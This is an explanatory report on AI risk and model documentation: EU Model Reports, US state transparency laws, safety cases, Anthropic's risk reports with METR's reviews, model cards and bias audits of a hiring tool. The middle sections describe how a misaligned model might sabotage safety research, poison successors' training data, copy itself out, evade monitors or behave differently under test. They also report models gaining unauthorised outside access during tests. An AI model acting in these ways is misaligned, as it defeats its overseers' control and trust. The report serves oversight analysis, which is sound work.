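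Suppose a provider sets the threshold for a higher tier, which calls for stronger safeguards, at 50% on a test of cyberattack skills. Its new model scores 35%. If outsiders raised earlier models' scores by 10 points through better prompting, and upgrades after release added another 8, the provider should add a margin of 18 points, plan for a score of 53% and put the stronger safeguards in place now. The code requires the margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that people get around, but it lets the provider decide how large the margin should be.

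The provider must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. The employer's trigger of 890 applicants with career gaps is a condition of this kind. A useful condition is one that someone could observe, such as "Outside testers raise the score above 50%," rather than a general statement like "The risk increases."

For each relevant evaluation, the provider reports the results, how it ran and scored the test, and how it tried to draw out the model's best performance. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples let an official see what the test looked like, but they are too few to reliably reveal an occasional fault. If the scoring went wrong in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five would show it. An official would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run. The AI Office can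 ask for more, and has good reason to when the justification depends heavily on a single test result.

Outside evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and confidentiality agreements may limit what the provider can attach. A provider that used no outside evaluator for its tests has to show that one of the code's exceptions applied.

After release, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the report's justification. A serious incident, a better testing method or a new tool that makes the model more capable could do this. If the provider changes the model itself, it must finish the update before it releases the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or the provider will release a more capable one in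 less than a month.

The AI Office normally receives the full report by the day the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the provider immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes. The public could therefore use a model for about three weeks before the Office sees its test results. The code also doesn't require the provider to wait for approval after submitting the report.

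### Transparency reports and internal-use summaries in three US states

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois details below come from the version the state Senate passed.

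Under all three, a developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report includes basic information such as the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. In Illinois, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in a system card or model card. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

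A summary can be much less detailed than the EU's Model Report, because the Illinois bill does not require sample outputs, a safety margin or the conditions under which the developer would change its mind. But anyone can read the transparency report, while the Model Report goes to a regulator.

Illinois defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's staff use needs no transparency report. The states instead require a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

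| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Usual interval | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for the risk framework and yearly outside audit |

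The developer may propose a different reasonable schedule. In Illinois, the summaries are exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public may never learn what they contain.

The laws also require large developers to publish a risk framework and follow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. That is a fair reason to keep voluntary promises separate from legal ones in a fast-moving field, but a regulator can hold the company only to the framework that the law covers. If that framework describes internal risk management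 in general terms, the regulator has little to check an internal-use summary against.

### What the threshold of 10^26 operations counts

The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. Lawmakers chose computing power because developers can estimate it before a model exists, but they have to test the model to learn its capabilities.

The Illinois definition counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 4 × 10^25 in later training would total 1.1 × 10^26 and be covered, although its original run alone is below the 10^26 threshold. A company's figure below 10^26 therefore shows that a model is exempt only if the figure includes all later training.

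The definition is also ambiguous because it does not mention abandoned training runs or the operations a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one. A developer could therefore spend heavily on a large model that it never releases, use it to improve a smaller one, and not publish a transparency report for either.

One model above the training-compute threshold makes a company a "frontier developer", but the company must publish transparency reports only for its models above that threshold. It could therefore owe a report on one model and none on another that was trained with less compute but was better at dangerous tasks.

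The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the states' figure, so the EU's rules also cover models trained with less computation, but they risk covering too many. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, adding tests of capability, or giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Raising the threshold alone would also exempt any highly capable model trained with less computation than the new figure.

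### Safety cases

The justification in a Model Report is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have had safety cases for decades. The writer states the main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, and attaches evidence to each. A critic can then point to the claim or inference that fails.

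A developer can argue that an AI model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model would not try. The claim of inability is usually the easiest to test, but it stops being true as models improve. The claim that a model would not try could in principle still hold for more capable models, but a tester who sees good behaviour has to rule out that the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

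The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died, criticised a safety case whose writers had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Having a reviewer try to refute the argument gives some protection against this.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first attempt at a risk report. It argued that the models in use in summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions, meaning actions in pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. An internal Anthropic team and METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both reviewed the report.

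### Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had grown to 186 pages by August 2026. It covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, for the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable was "Model 2", which only Anthropic's staff used. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low".

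The misalignment section covers models with wide access inside an organisation. Anthropic describes eight ways such a model could lead to catastrophe. It could deliberately do poor safety research, either in general or on chosen projects. It could hide flaws in code or poison the training data of its successors. It could copy itself to outside computers or run unnoticed on Anthropic's own computers. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with major governments.

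For each kind of misalignment, the company considers roughly how likely it is, how much harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and how likely safeguards are to fail. The argument depends on seven main premises, each open to an objection.

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably cannot undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. This lets Anthropic treat the absence of visible plotting as a sign that there is little of it. However, a model that was good enough at hiding would produce the same clean record. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the chance that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

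2. Known misalignment would do little expected harm. Staff have seen worrying behaviour, which they attribute to models trying to do well at a task, and judged none of it catastrophic. But they can only judge the cases they have found and read. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

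3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in most situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic did not see it in earlier models with similar training, and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave did so conspicuously. Neither comparison is close. Anthropic acknowledges that behaviour may change suddenly as models grow, and misbehaviour that arises by accident need not be as obvious as misbehaviour that researchers built in.

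4. Severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations would do little expected harm. To cause a catastrophe, a model would have to get many steps right, and Anthropic judges that current models cannot. This premise weakens with each more capable model.

5. Safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe. For most internal threats, Anthropic expects a model to need several attempts, some of which would take place where monitors are looking. If monitors had an independent 30% chance of catching each of ten attempts, they would catch at least one 97% of the time. The trouble is that attempts by one model are not independent, and a trick that fools a monitor once may fool it ten times. For misalignment that affects most situations, Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work.

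6. The eight routes cover the serious possibilities. Staff looked for others and found none that changed the conclusion. A search by the company's own staff is weak evidence that no ninth route exists, and an outside team with different experience might find one.

7. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low. Such a person would have to plant a hidden behaviour, get it past the monitoring and have a reason to want a catastrophe. That last point is a judgement about people, and no test of a model can support it.

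The premises also depend on one another. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 10% chance that this would lead to catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 20% chance that safeguards fail. Multiplying these invented figures gives a risk of 0.04%. But if the model would be good at hiding misalignment, its clean test record is weaker evidence and the monitors work less well, so the first figure might rise to 10% and the last to 80%. The risk would then be 0.8%, 20 times as high.

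An assessor who sees a 10% chance that the model could hide in this way should put the overall risk at about 0.12%, three times the original figure. More than two thirds of that risk comes from the unlikely case that the model can hide. Gathering more evidence about covert capabilities would therefore strengthen this argument more than putting the same effort into most other premises.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several disclosures by Anthropic that make the first premise harder to accept. They include training in which models' written reasoning could affect their grades, and a case where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning regardless of what it then does. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing facts that weaken its own case.

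Anthropic later found that a search of its own records had missed a security incident. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only after staff gathering transcripts for METR in August came across a set the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

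These incidents show that a record of known misalignment can be incomplete for seven months, and that preparing for an outside review can reveal missing cases. They do not refute the premise about covert capabilities, because the models were not hiding anything in them. Under the EU code, a serious incident of this kind can be grounds for updating a Model Report.

### METR's reviews and the finding on AI research

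In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

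In effect, the reviewers accepted the conclusion mainly because a catastrophe would require more skill than the models had. That reasoning for approving Model 2 would not support approving a much more capable successor. In a Model Report, "the model can carry out these steps reliably" would belong among the conditions that would invalidate the justification.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could criticise its reasoning but not check it against the underlying records.

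METR's earlier reviews were similar. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how useful the model was. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

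Even if METR agrees with the conclusion every time, the argument matters because a weak argument won't show when its conclusion stops being true. The same flawed staff survey could have produced much the same results for a more dangerous model.

METR has also tried writing the risk assessment itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. When an outside assessor writes the report, the developer no longer controls how the argument is framed, but the assessor still depends on the companies for information.

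Access improved in October, when Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

The first large result came on 5 November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In May, it had criticised the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

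Readers outside the company cannot check most of the evidence behind the estimate. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), applied the finding to the August report. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of research, and the company had concluded in August that it had not reached that threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that the report understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly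 crossed the threshold already. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement while much of the evidence remains redacted.

Faster progress also makes a risk report go out of date sooner. The August report described the models of 15 July, and METR's review of its research section appeared almost four months later. At twice the earlier pace, as much progress happens in that time as used to happen in more than seven months. A provider that updated its Model Report only every six months, the EU code's normal maximum for its most capable models, would let a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace pass between updates.

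## Model documentation

Every risk assessment relies on facts that developers record in model documentation. The term covers at least five kinds of document, which differ in how much of the product they describe and who reads them.

| Document | What it describes | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset datasheet | One collection of data: its origin, contents and gaps | Developers who may train or test a model on it |
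| Model card | One trained model: its uses, test results and weaknesses | Companies choosing a model, often the public |
| System card | A whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model | Customers, researchers, often the public |
| Supplier fact sheet | An AI service as its supplier offers it, including performance and security | Buyers |
| Technical file | Everything an official needs to check a product against the law | Regulators and notified bodies |

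The difference between a model and a system matters a good deal in hiring. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical screening product into five stages. Software extracts information from the application and the job description, converts it into numbers, scores each applicant and draws up a shortlist, and then a person decides. If the first stage fails to recognise a Polish engineering degree, the scoring model never receives it. A model card based on tests of the scoring model alone would not reveal this fault, but a system card should.

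Companies use the names "model card" and "system card" loosely. In late 2025 Google called its document on Gemini 3 a model card and Anthropic called its document on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a system card, although both covered much more than the model's basic properties. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared them with documents from three other developers and found large differences in scope and depth. For example, Google's included sustainability, while Anthropic's included tests of whether the model cheats to earn rewards in training.

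### The original model cards and datasheets

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They had in mind a record of one or two pages with nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, date and version;
- intended use, including uses to avoid;
- factors that may affect performance, such as groups of people, instruments and surroundings;
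- metrics, and the reasons for choosing them;
- evaluation data;
- training data;
- quantitative analyses, with results for each factor and for combinations of factors;
- ethical considerations;
- caveats and recommendations.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, first circulated in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2021. It borrows its idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet of operating characteristics. Its questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labelling, permitted uses, distribution and maintenance. For the screening tool's training data, the most useful answer might concern the labels. If "good applicant" means someone recruiters invited in the past, the model learns those recruiters' habits, including any dislike of career gaps.

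Researchers at IBM proposed the supplier fact sheet in 2019. They modelled it on the declarations manufacturers in other industries make that their products meet a standard. The fact sheet covers the AI service the customer buys, because the supplier may combine several models in one service.

### The technical file in Annex IV

All of these formats began as voluntary proposals. The EU AI Act requires a technical file for high-risk systems, which the provider must finish before the system goes on the market and keep up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*. For hiring tools, this duty starts on 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the file's minimum contents in nine points.

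| Point | What the provider must include, where applicable |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, provider, version and its relation to earlier versions; connections to other hardware and software; software versions and update requirements; forms of sale, such as a download; required hardware; photographs if the system is part of a physical product; user interface; instructions for use |
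| 2. Development | (a) Development steps and any third-party models or tools; (b) the system's logic, design choices, assumptions, goals and trade-offs; (c) architecture and computing resources; (d) datasheets on the training data; (e) an assessment of the human oversight needed; (f) changes planned in advance; (g) tests, including tests for discriminatory effects, with dated and signed reports; (h) cybersecurity |
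| 3. Functioning and control | Capabilities and limits, accuracy overall and for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, oversight measures, and the input data the system needs |
| 4. Metrics | Why the chosen performance measures suit this system |
| 5. Risk management | The process that Article 9 requires |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's lifetime |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or a detailed account of how the provider met the requirements without them |
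| 8. Declaration | A copy of the provider's formal declaration that the system complies |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | How the provider will evaluate performance in use, including its monitoring plan |

Point 4 is hard to answer well. If the vendor of the screening tool measures how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, it has to explain why it relies on their judgment instead of checking whether the people hired went on to do the job well. That check is also flawed, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

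If the vendor intends to retrain the model every quarter, it can describe the retraining and the expected performance in its original file under point 2(f). Under the Act, a change that the provider planned and assessed in this way is not a "substantial modification", so the provider need not repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. An unplanned change of the same size might require a new assessment.

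Point 7 will take more work than it appears to, because a vendor writing its file now would have to explain most of its compliance in its own words, with only one harmonised standard available by October 2026, as the European Parliament noted.

A company sometimes becomes the provider of another company's existing system, for instance by turning a general document-search product into a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the original provider must then, where relevant, give the new one technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified beforehand that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A company planning such a conversion should therefore read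 the original product's terms first.

### A simplified form for smaller companies

The original Act let small and medium-sized companies supply the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The amendments extended this to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover, according to a trade association's guide, ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026). A company that chooses the simplified route must use the Commission's form, and notified bodies must accept it.

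Until the Commission publishes the form, a small vendor has to start from the full list. Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of guiding questions, which offers some help for hiring products.

A shorter form would reduce the writing, but it may not improve what developers write. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a staff workshop at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer, presented 14 requirements drawn from the Act, and an outside researcher helped run the workshop. Staff prioritized requirements that helped users or their own development work, and saw those that mainly served outside verification as box-ticking. Developers could easily see test logs and signed reports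 the same way, although a regulator needs them most. This was one company with no high-risk products, so its staff had less at stake than the vendor's would.

### Who receives what about a general-purpose model

If the vendor builds its next version on another company's large language model, that company holds much of the information the vendor needs for its technical file. The EU's Code of Practice addresses this with the *Model Documentation Form*, which describes a general-purpose model and is separate from the Model Report on severe risks.

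The form specifies whether the information in each field is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers" (companies that build their own systems on the model). The table shows how this varies.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | The same range |
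| Computation used in training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | No |
| How the provider processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steps against identifiable biases in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

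The number of parameters is an example of this graded disclosure. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. If a model has 73 billion, the provider gives the AI Office a figure accurate to within about 1%, such as 7.3 × 10^10. National authorities and the screening vendor learn only that the number is between 50 and 100 billion. The highest band is "more than 1 trillion", so they cannot distinguish a model with 1.2 trillion parameters from one with 5 trillion. A plausible reason for using bands is that competitors could use a precise figure to estimate running costs, while a company choosing a model for its product seldom needs one.

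Model providers must offer companies like the vendor their share of the information without waiting for a request, according to the *Transparency Chapter*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant part of the code. Providers keep the authorities' share until the AI Office asks for it, either on its own initiative or for a national authority. The Office must state its legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for items strictly necessary to the task. A "yes" in either authority column therefore means that officials can obtain the information, though they may never have read it.

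The form's recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, of which roughly 1,100 are for companies building on the model. Providers must update the documentation when relevant facts change, keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market, and protect the records from unintended alterations. Many open-source models are exempt from this part of the code, unless they pose systemic risk.

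The division of fields causes a hiring vendor the most trouble with bias. The vendor must test its product for discriminatory effects, but the form does not give it the model provider's account of what the provider did about biases in the training data. The vendor can ask for more, and under the code the provider commits to supplying necessary additional information within 14 days in ordinary circumstances, subject to protection of trade secrets. The amended Act also requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs.

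Punzi and colleagues warn that such gaps may prevent a provider from collecting the evidence it needs to show compliance. Paul and Nandy (2026) are less worried. In *Governance-as-Code*, they argue that a company building on a model owes documentation only for the layers it controls, such as its own training data and the documents its system searches, and can rely on the model provider's published summary for the rest. The missing information hinders the screening vendor more in explaining a problem than in finding one. The vendor doesn't need to know anything about the original training data to measure whether its product wrongly rejects people with career gaps. But it would need the model provider's help to find out why, or to predict which other groups may fare badly.

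### A bad model card and a good one

A vendor could satisfy a hurried buyer with this invented card:

> Screening model 2.1 is an AI model for screening job applications. It was trained on a large, diverse set of applications, is 80% accurate, and has been tested for fairness. It may sometimes make mistakes, so users should apply human judgement.

The card has entries for training data, performance, fairness and limitations, but a reviewer cannot check any of them. The same vendor could have written this instead:

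| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, finished 12 October 2026; replaces 2.0 |
| Intended use | Scoring English-language applications for office jobs, to help recruiters decide whom to interview |
| Uses to avoid | Warehouse, driving and care jobs; automatic rejection without a recruiter |
| Training data | 310,000 applications to 12 employers in Ireland, 2020–2025. The model learned to predict whom recruiters had invited to interview. Details in the datasheet |
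| Test data | 4,000 applications to three other employers. Two recruiters read each one without seeing the score, and a third settled disagreements. They would have invited 1,500 applicants |
| Results at a threshold of 60 | The model passed 1,100 of those 1,500 applicants, and 400 of the other 2,500 |
| Change from version 2.0 | 40 of the 4,000 test applicants moved across the threshold |
| Known weaknesses | Only 40 test applicants had a career gap of over a year. The vendor has not measured errors for them separately |
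| Evidence | Test report signed by the head of testing, 9 October 2026; available to customers on request |

The reviewer can calculate from the counts that the model agreed with the recruiters on 80% of the 4,000 applicants, including 1,100 it passed and 2,100 it rejected. The bad card gives the same accuracy, but with the counts the reviewer can also see that rejecting everyone would have matched the recruiters' decisions 62.5% of the time. The model wrongly rejected 400 people, who were 10% of all applicants but 27% of those who deserved an interview. A vendor that published only a percentage could choose the more flattering one.

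Next, the reviewer can compare the card with the planned use. An employer that wants to hire warehouse staff should stop at the third row. The reviewer can also ask for the names of the 12 training employers and the three test employers, and check that none appears on both lists. If one did, the model might have done well on the test partly because it had already learned that employer's preferences.

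The row on weaknesses matters most for this employer. People with career gaps make up 1% of the vendor's test applicants but 8% of the employer's own. If the model wrongly rejected 25% of the 40 such people in the vendor's test instead of 10%, it would make six more errors. Its overall rate of wrongful rejection would rise by only 0.15 percentage points, so nobody could detect the problem from that figure. The employer therefore has to run its own test, and the bias assessment report would give the results for each group.

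Readers also cannot tell from the card whether its numbers are true. A reviewer who doubts the figure of 1,100 would need the signed report, the recruiters' individual decisions and perhaps an auditor.

### How complete published documentation is

Most evidence on documentation quality comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from the site in *What's Documented in AI?* (2024). Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often left out those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. If better cards attract users, developers have some commercial reason to write them.

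Mamirov and colleagues looked at 100 Hugging Face model cards in 2025 and rated 11 topics on each as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias, often superficially, and only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's behaviour. The cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about usage. This variety makes it hard to compare thousands of cards with software, although a person can usually guess that "How to use" and "Usage" mean the same thing.

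The researchers then scored 50 models on public documentation from any source. For each item in their framework, a search tool gathered evidence and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. Scoring all 50 cost less than $3. Some large developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

The 50 models lost the most points for deceptive behaviour, 148 of the 200 available (4 per model), or 74%. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations, or confident false statements, and 58% for child safety evaluations. Running the method on many kinds of model shows that it works at scale, but not that the three language models' votes were right.

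The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators. Its December 2025 edition covered 13 companies, whose average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies, so the same companies did not necessarily disclose less. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14.

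In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues placed xAI among the best-documented companies and the Index placed it last. The two studies measured different things. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of their score to safety evaluation and critical risks, and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on subjects such as resistance to attacks and dangerous uses. The Index gives more weight to training data, computing power and what happens after release. A buyer who quotes either score should first check which subjects it covers.

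Scoring weights that suit a frontier model can also mislead buyers of ordinary products. In Mamirov and colleagues' framework, the screening tool could lose 5 points for not discussing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but only 3 for omitting fairness and bias, although an employer would reasonably want fairness and bias to count for more.

Completeness scores also don't measure whether the contents are true. If the vendor falsely wrote that its model had passed 1,400 of the 1,500 deserving applicants, the card would be just as complete and should get the same score. The score also wouldn't show that the test applicants differed from the employer's, or that the card described last year's version. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that providers might write documentation to raise their scores. They expect detailed criteria and comparisons over time to make this harder.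 That is plausible for empty sections, but these measures do little to prevent false numbers.

### Keeping documentation current

An accurate card can become wrong when the system changes. Paul and Nandy give the example of a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness and searches a collection of documents before it answers. Three weeks after the formal assessment, the team updates the collection, and the rate of false statements rises from 4% to 9%. The model is the same, so the change does not trigger a new assessment, and customers continue to read the old figure.

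Mamirov and colleagues found that major updates to a model rarely lead to matching updates of its documentation. The simplest remedy is version control, which programmers use to store every version of a file and see what changed between them. The vendor could keep the model card beside the model's code and block any release whose version number differs from the card's. Templates such as *TechOps* (2025), which covers technical documentation for the AI Act, include a section on versions and monitoring throughout a system's life.

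Developers can also generate part of the card automatically. If the testing software writes its results straight into the card at each release, nobody can copy a number wrongly or leave an old one in place. Language models can draft the rest, but Gebru and colleagues did not want people to automate datasheets, because they hoped that answering the questions would make a dataset's creators think about its flaws. A sensible division is to generate the numbers automatically and have a named person write the intended use and known weaknesses.

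A machine-readable card stores each fact in a fixed field that software can find. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes such a format for the rules that an AI agent must follow, to supplement cards that only describe the agent. For the screening tool, a rule might prohibit sending a rejection letter until a recruiter has read the application, and the software could enforce the rule by blocking the letter. A checking program rejects a policy card if, for example, a required field is missing or the expiry date comes before the start date, but it cannot check whether the recruiter read the application carefully.

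Structured cards also make it cheaper to compare a system with several laws. Yang and colleagues asked 12 practitioners to fill in their model card format, which took 28 minutes on average. Language models then checked the cards against five sets of rules in under two minutes, at a cost of about $3. The models' scores for possible violations had a correlation of 0.63 with experts' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is accurate enough to help a small company find likely gaps, but a lawyer should still read the result. The check depends on what the practitioners wrote, so a card with false information could pass.

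Paul and Nandy go furthest, with 43 pass-or-fail tests that run before release, at release and during use. One test compares the chatbot's current document collection with the one it had at the time of the assessment, and requires a new assessment if they differ. On two business systems, the tests found everything a manual expert audit had found, with about 75% less labour. Two systems are a small sample, and the result does not show that the tests would find what the auditors missed. Someone also has to choose the pass marks, and Paul and Nandy want each choice written down with its reasons so that others can challenge it.

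For the screening tool, these methods would detect a retrained model or an employer raising the threshold from 60 to 70. They would work less well for a change in the applicants, such as a rise in the share with career gaps. Software could count the gaps, but it could not identify wrongful rejections until recruiters had read a new sample of rejected applications. The vendor would have to get those judgements from its customers before it could correct the card.

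## Bias assessment reports

The vendor's model card gives one set of results for all applicants, while a bias assessment report breaks the results down by group. The table shows what each part of the report might contain for the screening tool.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision tested | Whether an applicant gets an interview, at a threshold of 60 |
| Version | 2.0, which the employer used at the time |
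| Data source and dates | 4,250 applications to this employer for office jobs, January to May 2026 |
| Groups and missing group data | Sex and race, as applicants gave them on a voluntary form. 250 people left it blank |
| Metrics and reasons | Selection rates, because a rejected applicant loses the chance of an interview. Error rates for a sample that recruiters reread |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval for every comparison |
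| Causes examined | The job applied for; how the model counts work experience |
| Remedies | Retrain the model, then repeat the test |
| Conclusion | Women in one racial group get far fewer interviews than men in the other. Do not use version 2.1 until it has passed the same test |

### Selection rates and impact ratios

A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool selects, which in this example means scoring them 60 or higher. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The example has 4,000 applicants whom the analyst can identify as belonging to one of two racial groups, A or B.

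| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in A | 1,500 | 615 | 41% | 1.00 |
| Men in B | 500 | 185 | 37% | 0.90 |
| Women in A | 1,500 | 495 | 33% | 0.80 |
| Women in B | 500 | 125 | 25% | 0.61 |

An analyst who looked only at race would find that the tool selected 1,110 of the 3,000 applicants in A (37%) and 310 of the 1,000 in B (31%), a ratio of 0.84. One who looked only at sex would find that it selected 800 of 2,000 men (40%) and 620 of 2,000 women (31%), a ratio of 0.775. Both ratios are higher than the 0.61 for women in B compared with men in A, because the race ratio combines these women with the men in B, who do fairly well, and the sex ratio combines them with three times as many women from A. At the selection rate for men in A, 205 women in B would have got an interview instead of 125.

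US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, under which they generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact" on a group. It is a screening rule, not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). In the example, the tool passes on race, narrowly fails on sex and clearly fails for women in B.

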